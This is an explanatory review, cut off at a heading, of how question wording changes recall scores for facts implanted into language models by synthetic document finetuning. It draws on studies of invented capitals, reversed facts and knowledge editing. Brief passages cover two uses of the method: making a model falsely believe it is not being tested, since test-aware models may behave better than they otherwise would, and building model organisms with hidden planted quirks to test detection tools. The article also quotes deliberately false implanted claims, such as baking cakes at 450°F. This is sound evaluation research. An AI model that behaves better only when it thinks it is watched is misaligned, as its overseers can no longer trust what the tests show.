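# How question wording affects tests of knowledge implanted by finetuning, and how many wordings a stable score needs

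## Implanting a fact and asking for it back

Researchers can teach a language model a new statement, true or false, by training it further on text that treats the statement as true. They then ask the model questions to check whether it learned the statement. The statement is called an *implanted fact*, and the share of questions the model answers in line with it is the *recall score*. Such tests are common in AI safety research, but their results depend on question wording enough to be a problem.

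Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Meta's chat model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to hold that bakers set the oven to 450°F (about 230°C) for cakes, an implanted fact that recurs across many studies. The usual figure is 350°F (about 175°C). Suppose the model answers 450°F when a tester asks, "What oven temperature do professional bakers recommend for cakes?" but 350°F when the tester asks, "I'm about to put a sponge in, what should I set the oven to?" Its recall score is 100% on the first question and 0% on the second, and the combined score of 50% is hard to interpret.

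That exchange is hypothetical, but researchers have recorded similar ones. Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on a false law of gravity, in which the force weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems but correctly identified it as false when asked to critique a text containing it. However, a request for criticism invites doubt, so the two tasks differed in more than wording.

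In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a small open model, Pythia-410M, on invented capitals, always in sentences like "The capital of X is Y." The model supplied the right city for 99.5% of the facts tested when given the opening "The capital of X is", but for none of them when given "- Capital of X:". Of the eight wordings they tried, the four that end in "of X is" averaged 94%, and the other four averaged under 2%. The average across all eight is 48%, which is far from the score on any single wording. Only the wording differed between success and failure, although this is an extreme case, with a small model and one sentence pattern repeated throughout training.

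### How synthetic documents implant a fact

Finetuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen body of text. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the text becomes more probable. In *synthetic document finetuning* (SDF), another language model writes the text, which consists of thousands of invented documents that all treat the fact as true. Slocum and colleagues based their procedure on one that Wang and colleagues had published earlier in 2025 together with four question-based tests of belief. The procedure has three steps.

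1. **Describe a world in which the fact is true.** The description runs to several paragraphs and supplies background, reasons and consequences. For the cake model it needs more than a number. The claims that *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) lists for the cake documents include a reason for the hot oven: it gives a dark crust and makes the cake rise within 45 minutes. Other claims recommend butter straight from the freezer and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The background also heads off contradictions. If gravity follows a cube law, somebody has to decide whether the Earth's year changes length.

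2. **Generate varied documents from the description.** A language model proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then specific ideas within each type, then full texts, which it criticises and revises. Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 documents per fact. At roughly 500 tokens (word fragments) each, a set cost about $80 to generate with the model they mostly used.

3. **Train on the documents as if they were ordinary web text.** The model learns to predict each document piece by piece, as it did in its original training. Slocum and colleagues mix in an equal number of real web pages. They also open each synthetic document with a short tag that the model sees but does not learn to produce. Both measures stop the model from bringing up oven temperatures in conversations about something else.

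When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents in step 2 with paraphrases of the description, the model answered direct questions about as well as before, but it got much worse at using the fact in tasks that touched on it only indirectly. Making the documents more realistic mattered little, but making them agree with the description and state the fact clearly helped a lot.

Apollo Research, a group that tests models for misaligned behaviour, modified step 3 in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. It dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages as well, to make the implanted fact come up more readily. Two models with the same label, "SDF, cake fact", can therefore differ in how easily a question brings out the fact.

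Another way to implant a fact is to train on question-answer pairs, which Slocum and colleagues tried using invented conversations. In one, a user planning a course for apprentice chefs asks about temperature standards, and the assistant insists on 450°F. Training on both sides of the conversation implanted the fact as well as documents did, but training on the assistant's replies alone, the usual practice, worked less well.

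The two kinds of training text create different problems for a tester. A model trained on question-answer pairs may do well on a test question simply because it resembles one from training. If the training text was only articles and textbook passages, the model has to answer using a fact it has seen only in prose, so almost any question is a new form for it.

Direct weight editing uses no training text. AlphaEdit, the method Slocum and colleagues tested, takes an instruction such as "The optimal temperature for cake baking is 350F → 450F". It searches for the layer of the network that holds the old association, then computes a small change to that layer so that the subject leads to the new ending, while leaving many other facts unchanged. This suits short substitutions, but the cake fact is a set of claims with reasons attached. Slocum and colleagues had to split such sets into single sentences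 first, and the edited models often learned one claim without the rest.

Researchers can also put the fact in the prompt without changing any weights. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, combine this with SDF. They finetune one model on documents about thousands of facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a marked slot, so that the model will treat whatever later appears in the slot as known. On simple questions about facts the model had never trained on, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% for the original model to 86% with ten thousand training facts. The method's appeal is that it avoids the new training run that ordinary SDF needs for every new set of facts.

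### Four kinds of fact

How well finetuning implants a fact depends on what the model already knew. Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 test facts into four categories, and Sutradhar and Roger still use them.

| Category | What stands against the fact | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After knowledge cutoff | Nothing: the supposed event postdates the model's original training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
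| Before knowledge cutoff | Reports of a recent event, but no basic knowledge of the world | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Basic scientific or historical knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The cake fact is classed as egregious, as is a claim that Western intelligence services faked the Berlin Wall. Results on the cake fact therefore come from the hard end of the range.

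The category of a fact also affects how to read its score. Facts dated after the cutoff often sound plausible, and the model already gave many answers consistent with them before finetuning. It also declined to answer about half the time, compared with a fifth for the finetuned model, and Slocum and colleagues left these refusals out of the score. A recall score of 80% on such a fact means little unless the tester has also put the same questions to the model before finetuning.

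### What people do with implanted facts

Much earlier finetuning work added information that a model lacked. Anthropic uses synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to help align its Claude models, training them on documents that fit Claude's constitution. Others implant false facts on purpose. Sutradhar and Roger give the example of making a model believe it is not being tested during a safety test, since a model that spots the test may behave better than it otherwise would. Implanted falsehoods can also overwrite dangerous knowledge by teaching a model a plausible but wrong account of a hazardous subject.

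The cake fact comes from another line of work, in which researchers build "model organisms", models with a known, planted oddity, to test methods for finding hidden ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 of them with seven training methods to learn whether the training method affects how easily tools that look inside a model can find the oddity. In one family of models, the oddity was a set of eight false claims about cakes. A model that shows its oddity more often might be easier to catch for that reason alone. So before comparing the tools, they adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the models in each family showed the oddity about equally often on a fixed set of prompts.

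That rate is effectively a recall score, and the whole comparison depends on it. If two cake models match on one set of prompts but would differ on another, the experiment has not fully removed the difference it was meant to remove.

In other work, researchers use the score to decide whether to generate more documents, train for longer, or go ahead with the experiment that needed the implant. Apollo Research describes models that recall the fact well under direct questioning and then show no sign of it in the later test. Without a reliable recall score, researchers can't tell whether such a model ignored the fact or never learned it. When the implant is a harmless falsehood meant to replace dangerous knowledge, even a score of 95% may be too low. The remaining 5% of questions could be the ones that bring back the original knowledge, and someone looking for it can keep rephrasing.

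### The parts of a question

A *wording* is the exact text of a question about a fact. Its *request form* is the pattern used to request the answer, and its *answer format* is how the model must reply. Here are five wordings for the cake fact.

| Wording | Request form | Answer format |
|---|---|---|
| What oven temperature do professional bakers recommend for cakes? | Direct question | Free text |
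| Which oven setting do professionals advise for baking a cake? | Direct question | Free text |
| For cakes, professional bakers preheat the oven to | Sentence to complete | Free text |
| - Recommended oven temperature for cakes: | List entry | Free text |
| Do professional bakers recommend (A) 350°F or (B) 450°F for cakes? | Direct question | Choice between two options |

The top two rows differ only in vocabulary. The third and fourth change the form of the request, the kind of change that took the capitals model from near-perfect recall to none. The last changes the answer format, which also changes the score a model would get by guessing. A model that picks at random between two options scores 50%, while a model that has never encountered the idea of baking cakes at 450°F will hardly ever produce that number without being shown it. Published scores sometimes combine formats. The "False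 Fact Alignment" score in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages three kinds of test, one of them a two-option choice.

If a tester asks the cake model 20 questions and 13 answers agree with 450°F, the recall score is 65%. For a false fact, a high score therefore means many wrong answers. The cake fact also contains several claims, so the tester has to decide whether a reply that gives 350°F but recommends frozen butter counts as recalling the fact.

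Whether the test questions appeared in training also matters. A *held-out wording* is one that did not appear there. Apollo Research found that adding its test prompts to the start of the training documents raised recall more than anything else it tried, but it also made some models poor chat assistants. Those prompts are then no longer held out, and a high score on them may not carry over to other prompts.

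A recall score measures only a model's answers. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* reports that a model that had not been finetuned on the false belief, but was simply told to pretend, scored 100% on all four of the belief tests mentioned above. *Belief depth* is a separate property, defined as how far an implanted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge when a model uses it, defends it or represents it internally.

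### Older work on wording

Wording was already a problem for tests of model knowledge before SDF. In 2019 Petroni and colleagues released LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences for testing which facts a language model had learned in its ordinary training. In a typical item, the model had to fill in the missing word in a sentence about where Dante was born. LAMA used one hand-written sentence pattern for each type of fact, so a model could answer wrongly because it lacked the fact or because the pattern suited it badly.

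Jiang and colleagues showed in 2020 that prompt wording accounted for a fair share of the failures on LAMA. They collected alternative patterns from Wikipedia and from automatic paraphrasing, and better prompts raised accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6% with no change to the model. A year later, Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model gave the same answer, right or wrong, across patterns with the same meaning. Their collection, ParaRel, holds 328 patterns for 38 types of fact. Consistency was poor in every model they tried.

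Those models are long out of date, but newer models still have the problem. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports a large gap between how often models correctly answer a question as first written and how often they correctly answer at least one paraphrase of it. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) points out that two models with the same knowledge can score differently because the benchmark's phrasing is closer to one model's training data.

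An advantage of implanting facts over this older work is that whoever trains a cake model has all the finetuning documents and can compare the test questions with them. Nobody knew how often, or in which sentences, Dante's birthplace appeared in the training data of the models in the LAMA tests. Having the documents makes it possible to study why changing only the wording changes the score. Anyone running such a test still needs to know how many wordings it takes to get a stable score.

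## Why a finetuned model answers one wording and fails another

If a finetuned model gives the implanted answer to one wording and not to another, it may have learned the fact so weakly that it can answer only the easiest wordings. Or it may have learned the fact well, but not how to give it in response to the other wording. More training on the fact might fix the first problem, but not necessarily the second. Ordinary finetuning can't show which explanation is right, because the model learns a fact and the sentence pattern around it at the same time. Jang and colleagues designed their experiment on invented capitals to separate the two.

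### Same facts, different practice

The experiment used 2,000 made-up pairs of country and capital and two copies of Pythia-410M, each trained in two stages. In stage one, both copies learned the same 1,000 pairs. The *statement-only model* was trained on each pair only as a sentence, "The capital of A is B." The *five-form model* was trained on that sentence and four other forms: "Capital of A: B.", "Name the capital of A: B.", a question followed by its answer, and a short exchange between a user and an assistant. The amount of training text was the same for both copies.

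In stage two, both copies trained on identical text, which gave the other 1,000 pairs only in the form "The capital of X is Y." Each new fact appeared about eleven times, scattered among Wikipedia passages. The researchers then tested 300 of the new facts with eight wordings and counted an answer as correct only if the model wrote out the right capital. These are the percentages correct, averaged over eight training runs.

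| Wording | Statement-only model | Five-form model |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is (the training sentence) | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |

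Stage two was identical for both models, so the gap between the columns must come from stage one, which ended before either model had seen the tested facts. Both models complete the training sentence almost perfectly and give the right capital about the same probability there, so nothing suggests that the five-form model learned the new facts better. Weak learning therefore can't explain why one model answers "- Capital of X:" nearly every time and the other never does.

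The practice carried over to new facts much better than to new wordings. "- Capital of X:" is a practised form with a dash in front, and "The capital of X:" is the practised "Name the capital of X:" without its verb. But "X's capital is" and "X capital:" share no pair of neighbouring words with anything from stage one, and the five-form model still fails on most questions worded those ways. Practice also lowered the score for "The city that is the capital of X is" by nine points.

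### The last words before the answer

In the statement-only column, only wordings that end like the training sentence succeed. To examine this, the researchers chose sixteen wordings in advance. For each one, they counted how many of the training sentence's final words came right before the answer. The country's name counts as one word, so "The main city of X is" shares three words with "The capital of X is".

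| Final words shared | Average correct | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | - Capital of X: (0.0%) | the only wording tested |
| One | 2% | X's capital city is (0.2%) | X's capital is (3.9%) |
| Two | 42% | The chief city in X is (8.5%) | The capital in X is (89.1%) |
| Three | 59% | The main city of X is (18.7%) | - Capital of X is (94.8%) |
| Four | 97% | The city that is the capital of X is (89.5%) | Indeed, the capital of X is (99.5%) |

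The averages rise steadily, but the two middle rows cover such a wide range that the number of shared words alone predicts little about a single wording. Much of that range depends on whether the wording keeps the word "capital". Among the wordings that do, the averages for one to four shared words are 2%, 72%, 92% and 97%. But "X's capital is" also keeps the word and hardly ever works, although a human reader would call it about the closest paraphrase.

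Text further from the answer affects the score much less than text just before it. With an unrelated 30-token passage in front of each request, the list entry "- Capital of X:" stayed at 0.0% and the training sentence went from 99.5% to 100%. Changing only the end of the list entry, from a colon to "is", raised its score from 0.0% to 94.8%. A tester who varies the opening of a question but not its ending may therefore find a stable score that would change under other wordings.

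### The hidden state before the answer

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a list of numbers, called the token's *hidden state*, which the model updates at each layer. It predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position, which Jang and colleagues call the *context state*. They tested the context state's role by moving it from one prompt to another.

The statement-only model gave 0.0% correct answers to "- Capital of X:". This rose to 96.3% when its context state at an early layer was replaced with the one from the same layer on "The capital of X is". Pasting in a random state of the same size had no effect, and neither did replacing the state at the country's name. Copying the context state from the list entry into the training sentence lowered the share of correct answers from 99.7% to 2.3%. The model had stored the facts even when it failed to produce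 them, and changing the state at one position determined whether it could.

The pasted state can't work only by supplying the answer, because a state taken from a request about a different country's capital restored 95.1% of answers, and one from a request about a currency restored 94.6%. Some of the effect comes from the word "is" alone, since the state from "The weather today is" restored 73.4% at the same layer. Two layers later, the weather state restored only 1.8%, while the state from the request about another country's capital still restored 70.1%. By then the useful part of the state depended on the request being about a country.

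The context state also matters during training. In another experiment, the researchers kept the training sentences the same but shifted the context state, during stage two only, towards the states that other request forms produce. They then tested the model without intervention. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%, compared with 10.0% after random shifts of the same size. This suggests that a model learns to give an answer from a particular internal state, and that a request that produces a different state may not elicit the answer.

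### Longer training and practice with requests

Training four times as long on the same sentences left recall at 0.0% in every run for the prompt "- Capital of X:" and raised it only from 2.4% to 4.5% for "The capital of X:". More passes over the same text may therefore do little to improve a low recall score.

Training on a small share of facts in other request forms helped much more. The researchers wrote some of the stage-two facts in the five forms and tested only facts that the model had seen as plain statements. With 1% of the facts in the five forms, accuracy on the list entry rose from zero to 12.2%. It reached 38.1% with 5% and 74.4% with 20%. When the researchers used that 5% for paraphrased statements instead, accuracy was only 0.3%.

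The practice didn't need to contain correct answers. When every country in stage one was paired with another country's capital, the model later answered with the list entry for 63.9% of the new facts. After practice on currencies, it did so for 90.0%. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* supports the same idea with a different task. In that 2026 study, the model had to work out from a few examples which property of a subject to supply. Finetuning on some subjects improved its answers about others, and the proposed explanation is that the model learned a new way to reach facts it already had.

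Recall scores may not be comparable between models, because adding question-answer pairs on unrelated subjects to one model's training could raise its score for the implanted fact without improving its knowledge of that fact.

### Too little variety in the training text

Training a model on questions doesn't always enable it to answer questions about a particular fact, because it may also store the fact in a form that questions don't retrieve. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, covering birth date, birth city, university, subject studied, employer and place of work. They then finetuned the models on questions about half of the people and asked the same kinds of question about the other half.

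With one biography per person, a model could recite the training text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half. With five biographies per person, each with different phrasing and sentence order, it answered 96.6%. Rephrasing the biographies without shuffling their sentences raised accuracy to 41%, and using five shuffled orders without rephrasing raised it to 70%, so sentence order mattered as well as phrasing.

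To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read a person's employer from the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it became nearly perfect. The model had tied the employer to the sentences before it, such as those about university and birthplace. A question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains only the person's name, so it lacks the text the model relies on. When the model had trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier could identify the employer almost perfectly before the text had given any of the six details.

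That helps explain why practice on questions about half the people failed here, while question practice worked so well for capitals. "The capital of X is Y" puts the country close to its capital and gives the model little else to tie the answer to. The biographies contained many misleading cues. A long synthetic article about bakeries could also contain one if 450°F always follows the same remark about dark crusts.

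Five versions are not a general standard. *SPA* (2026), which tests ways to teach a model the contents of Wikipedia passages, found five rewritten samples per passage too few. Five gave 58.2% accuracy and 27 did better, and the experiments went up to 3,200. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used 200 to 300 very short documents per invented entity in each language. Sutradhar and Roger trained their ordinary SDF models for one pass over 10,000 documents per fact.

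### The direction of the training sentence

Some wordings reverse the fact, giving the part that came second in training and asking for the part that came first. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne." When training put the description before the name, as in this example, the largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, supplied the right name for 96.7% of prompts that gave the description. When training put the name first, it supplied the right name for 0.0% of such prompts, and the right name was no more probable than a random one.

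Berglund and colleagues had already included 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the original order, and these did not help. Nor did adding other facts that appeared in both orders. In the capitals experiment, by contrast, practice on other facts repaired most of the failure on the list entry. A model that learns that cakes need 450°F may be unable to answer "What do professional bakers make at 450°F?" without training text that runs from temperature to cake, however much general practice it has had.

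Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. But the models may be learning the two directions as separate facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested several training methods that reduce failures on reversed questions. They found that models could answer in reverse only if training had explicitly made them predict the original subject. Evidence from inside the models fitted separate entries for the two directions better than one shared entry.

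Varied synthetic documents will probably sometimes mention a temperature before a cake, so SDF should be less prone to this failure than training on sentences that all put the cake first. It still makes sense to score reversed questions separately, because a model that fails all of them may have a stable answer in the direction it was trained on.

### Question-answer pairs, articles and numbers

Researchers often train a model on articles and test it with questions, and that mismatch can itself lower the score. In an extreme case, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025, *From Style to Facts*) finetuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after its knowledge cutoff. The model then answered only 11% of exam-style questions about the articles correctly.

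They then ran nearly 4,000 experiments that varied the type of fact, the training format and the test. Every format used about 10,000 characters of training text per fact. They kept only test questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts when its prompt contained the information. Accuracy was generally higher when the test resembled the training text, as the capitals experiment suggests.

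Resemblance between the training text and the test doesn't explain everything. Training on question-answer pairs worked better than training on Wikipedia-style articles, even when the test was to fill a gap in such an article. Training on articles gave no such advantage on questions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have trouble retrieving a fact from within a long document when asked for it directly, but they did not establish the cause.

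The finding seems to conflict with that of Slocum and colleagues, whose synthetic documents implanted facts as well as synthetic chats did. The amount of text may explain the difference. Ten thousand characters is roughly 2,500 tokens, while SDF on the cake fact used about 20 million tokens for one connected set of claims. Zhao and colleagues expected different trends with much more training text. Their result is therefore a better guide to small finetuning jobs than to full-scale SDF.

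Numbers were harder to implant than names or categories, particularly from articles. The finetuned models nearly always gave a number of the right size, but it was often wrong. In one training text, 578 people donated to a legal campaign, but the model answered 912. Zhao and colleagues could not explain why numbers are harder. The cake fact contains several numbers, including an oven temperature, a baking time and an amount of vanilla. A model that has learned only that professionals use a hot oven might answer 425°F to one wording and 450°F to another, so some apparent sensitivity to wording may arise because the model never learned the exact number.

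Accuracy also fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, even though the training text grew in proportion. A model with thousands of implanted facts may therefore score lower on recall than a model with one, even with the same wordings and the same amount of text per fact.

### Facts a model can recite but not use

Two questions can look like rewordings of each other even though one requires an extra step. To answer "Does a cake need a hotter oven than potatoes roasting at 400°F?", the cake model must recall 450°F and then compare it with 400°F. A wrong answer could come from an error in either step.

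*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of failure with biomedical and academic facts. In one example, a model learned from two training questions which protein is present in embryos and which drug targets that protein. The test question asked which drug targets the proteins present in embryos, without naming the protein. Across six models with one to eight billion parameters, direct recall was 97% to nearly 100%, but accuracy on two-step questions like this one was 5% to 18%.

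The researchers then copied the hidden state at the first item in the question, here the embryo, from one layer of the model to another, trying all pairs of layers. Copying between the best pair raised two-step accuracy by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2, for example from 12.4% to 50.4% in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Copying the state of an unrelated fact gave only 19.4%, so a general disturbance can't explain the gain.

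Dai and colleagues conclude that the model stores the new fact in early or late layers, while the computation that combines facts happens in the middle layers. Once a model can recite the training answers, its training error is close to zero, so little training signal remains to move the fact into the middle layers. They therefore added a training penalty that pulls the middle layer's state towards a later layer's. This nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions for two small Qwen models and raised it by about a fifth for two Llama models, without reducing recall.

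The layer-moving scores are upper limits because the researchers tried every layer and chose the most effective ones. Asking the Qwen model to reason step by step also raised its accuracy to 39.0%, so part of the failure comes from making it answer at once. The same question can therefore produce different scores depending on whether the model may write out its reasoning.

Recalling a fact well doesn't guarantee that a model can build on it, even when the fact comes from the model's original training. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) taught eleven models arbitrary labels that depended on facts they already knew, such as "crab" for places in Europe. They then tested whether the models extended the label to European places missing from the finetuning text. How well a simple classifier could read the underlying fact from the hidden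 state predicted success better than how well the model could recall it.

### When a wording brings back the old answer

A wording can also fail because the model retrieves the answer it learned before finetuning. This could not happen with the invented capitals, which had no true answers, but a false implanted fact usually contradicts a true one. With the cake fact, the original answer is 350°F, which the model learned from a great many recipes.

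Mentioning the old answer in a prompt can make a finetuned model return to it. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited models to give new answers to factual prompts, then put text about the old answer in front of the same prompts. The added text was an encyclopedia summary of the old answer, a repetition of it, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" Ordinary finetuning on the new fact was one of the methods they tested. The finetuned Llama 3 8B model gave the new answer to every original prompt and to between 71% and 88% of paraphrases. When text about the old answer came first, the model returned to that answer in 29% to 49% of cases.

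The researchers had selected these cases because they showed the effect, so the rates would probably be lower for a random set of facts. The finetuning was also a short edit, without the thousands of documents that SDF uses. The experiment still explains why an unrelated preamble can be harmless, as it was in the capitals experiment, while a relevant one is harmful.

The researchers traced the effect inside models whose weights had been edited directly. In the earlier layers, the added text weakened the build-up of the new answer at the subject's name. In later layers, some *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one position to another, brought the old answer to the last position, where the model chooses its next word. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) supports the view that editing leaves the old fact in place. In that study, researchers used a small set of edits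 to learn which parts of the model to switch off, and switching them off also recovered the original answers to other edited facts.

A wording can also lead a model towards the old answer without stating it. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024), 38% of edited facts reverted to the original answer during a conversation about related matters. One edited model named Richard Dawkins as the author of *Misery*, but its answers became confused once the conversation reached Dawkins's work as a biologist. Reversed questions can have the same effect. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) reports that an edited Llama 3 model answered nearly half of them with the new fact and gave the old one in most of the other cases.

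For the cake model, "My recipe says 350°F, but what do professionals use?" includes the competing answer. "I'm about to put a sponge in, what should I set the oven to?" doesn't, but it sounds more like a home-baking forum, where 350°F is standard, than an article about professional technique. Its style alone may therefore prompt the older answer, which is plausible but untested for this fact. A tester could check by asking in both forum and article styles and recording whether the wrong answers are 350°F or something else.

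Finetuning is also less effective at implanting a false fact when the original model strongly favours the truth. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the original model assigned to each of their 24 false facts in a multiple-choice question. That probability explained close to 60% of the variation between facts on most of their later tests of belief. Testers should therefore expect the older answer to reappear most often for the least plausible facts.

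Even so, a finetuned model doesn't always return to the old answer when that answer appears. After SDF on the cake fact, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B still answered 450°F, even though its reasoning mentioned 350°F as common advice. Tests of simple edits may overstate how easily mentioning the truth reverses a more thorough implant.

### From invented capitals to synthetic documents

The capitals experiment shows that a model can know a fact and still fail on a close paraphrase, but its numbers don't transfer directly to SDF. The experiment's main model was small and learned each fact from one repeated sentence, whereas SDF usually gives thousands of different documents to a much larger model that can already answer questions well.

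The effect of wording also depends heavily on the starting model. After statement-only practice, accuracy on "- Capital of X:" was 4.0% for Pythia-1.4B and 4.8% for Llama-3.2-1B, but 60.3% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With five-form practice, all three reached 99.7%. The models all have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, so size alone can't explain the gap. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models, different original training and instruction tuning could all change the effect. Since practice with requests removes most of the effect, an instruction-trained model should do far better on ordinary direct questions than the statement-only model did on list entries.

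The best evidence from SDF itself comes from Slocum and colleagues, who kept the training set at 40,000 texts and changed only the number of different prompts used to generate them, with paraphrases at the low end. More variety hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the fact.

The gains came on tests where the model had to apply the fact in a practical task, infer its consequences or use it in a rough calculation. For the cake fact, these tests included writing software for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

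SDF models may still be sensitive to wording despite their steady scores on direct questions, because an average over many questions can stay level while some wordings gain and others lose. Even the low end of the comparison was also far from the conditions in which Pythia failed, since paraphrases of a description several paragraphs long vary much more than one sentence about a capital.

Two other results from the same study suggest that the training text can still affect direct answers. For one egregious fact, replacing 40,000 different documents with 2,000, repeated to keep the amount of training equal, cut the score on open-ended questions from 80% to 50%. Scores for more plausible facts did not fall like this. In another test, rewriting the documents in everyday language lowered scores on some evaluations, most of all on one that used highly technical text. That looks like the same mismatch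 between training and test language. But the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the vocabulary may not be the whole cause.

An SDF model is therefore less likely to fail completely on a simple direct question than the capitals table might suggest. Its answers are more likely to differ when a wording reverses the fact, adds a step, uses an unfamiliar request form or evokes the older answer. The size of these differences depends on the model, the fact and the documents, so a tester has to measure them by rewording questions without changing their meaning.

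## Writing a set of questions that ask the same thing

To measure the effect of wording, a tester needs questions that differ in wording and in nothing else. "What oven temperature do professional bakers recommend for cakes?" and "I'm about to put a sponge in, what should I set the oven to?" look like two versions of one question. But a model that has learned that professionals bake hotter than people do at home could answer 450°F to the first and 350°F to the second without contradicting itself. It is easier to catch such differences before the test than to explain them afterwards, so the order of work matters:

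1. Decide which questions the score should speak for.
2. List the request forms that those questions take.
3. Write several wordings in each form.
4. Check that the wordings ask the same thing, and reject or regroup those that don't.
5. Hold some wordings out of the training text and out of any decision about training.

### Which questions the score should speak for

A tester may ask only twenty questions, but readers will take the score to apply to all questions of that kind. The tester should therefore specify the kind before writing them. It might be direct questions that users would type, requests in any form (including list entries and unfinished sentences), or tasks that use the fact without asking for it.

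Which wordings belong in the set depends on how the model will be used. Hardly any user of a chat assistant will type "- Recommended oven temperature for cakes:", so a test of how the model answers users' questions can leave that wording out. If the model will fill in recipe cards, that wording may be the most important one in the test.

Tasks need a separate score because a model may be able to recite a fact but not use it. One false fact that Sutradhar and Roger used was that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas. For each fact, they wrote eight tasks (such as planning a travel itinerary suited to the capital's climate and altitude), six questions about implications (such as which national capital in North America is the highest) and eight estimates (such as the capital's rough height above sea level). They reported a separate rate for each kind.

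Pooling different kinds of questions makes the score depend on how many of each kind the tester wrote. Suppose a model gets 90% on direct questions and 30% on tasks. With ten of each, the combined score is 60%. Adding ten more tasks of the same difficulty lowers it to 50%, although the model hasn't changed.

### What has to stay the same

Two wordings are *equivalent* if they call for the same answer whatever the truth turns out to be. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar standard when testing 23 models on rewritten benchmark questions. It allowed changes of vocabulary and sentence structure only where the truth conditions, the circumstances that would make a statement true, stayed the same. For an implanted fact, a person who believes it should give the same answer to both wordings, and so should a person who believes the original fact.

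A difference in score counts as an effect of wording only if the content of the question, the answer format, the amount of reasoning allowed and the scoring rule all stay fixed.

The tester should write the fact down as one sentence and check every wording against it. Slocum and colleagues describe 450°F in different places as the temperature professional bakers recommend, the standard temperature for cakes and the optimal one. Their training documents may support all three claims, but a question about one doesn't always have the same answer as a question about another. The cake fact also includes claims that aren't about oven temperature. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* lists adding boiling water to the batter and using vinegar for a tender crumb, so "What's the professional secret to a good cake?" has many answers that fit the implant and don't mention the oven.

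Rewording a question can accidentally change the format of the answer. Liu and Meng, in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, put 150 queries to five small models and found that rewording a request for a bare label or a single choice often made the model reply in conversational prose, even when the rewrite kept the content and random sampling was turned off. A program that accepts only "450°F" would mark "Most professionals go for 450°F" as wrong, and the tester would mistake a change of format for a failure of recall. Any instruction about format should therefore appear word for word in every prompt.

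An instruction such as "think it through" or "just give me the number" belongs in all the wordings or in none, because reasoning before answering may change the answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers drawn in varying proportions from two groups of people, such as Democrats and Republicans. Models that had to answer at once sided with the majority group more often than its share of the training data would suggest. Models that reasoned first stayed close to that share, but their training examples usually contained reasoning too, which may explain part of the difference. The effect may be smaller for facts implanted by SDF. Slocum and colleagues varied how long Qwen3-32B reasoned, up to about 1,200 tokens, and found no consistent change in its answers about six implanted facts.

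Slocum and colleagues grade replies with a second language model, the *judge*, and its instructions vary by kind of question, so the same reply can be scored differently in different tests. Suppose a reply about bakery kitchens mentions no temperature. If the question was about implications, the judge should normally count the reply as agreeing with the true fact, which lowers the implant's score. The judge should label the same reply ambiguous if the question asked for a rough estimate, and ambiguous replies are left out of the score.

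### Writing the wordings

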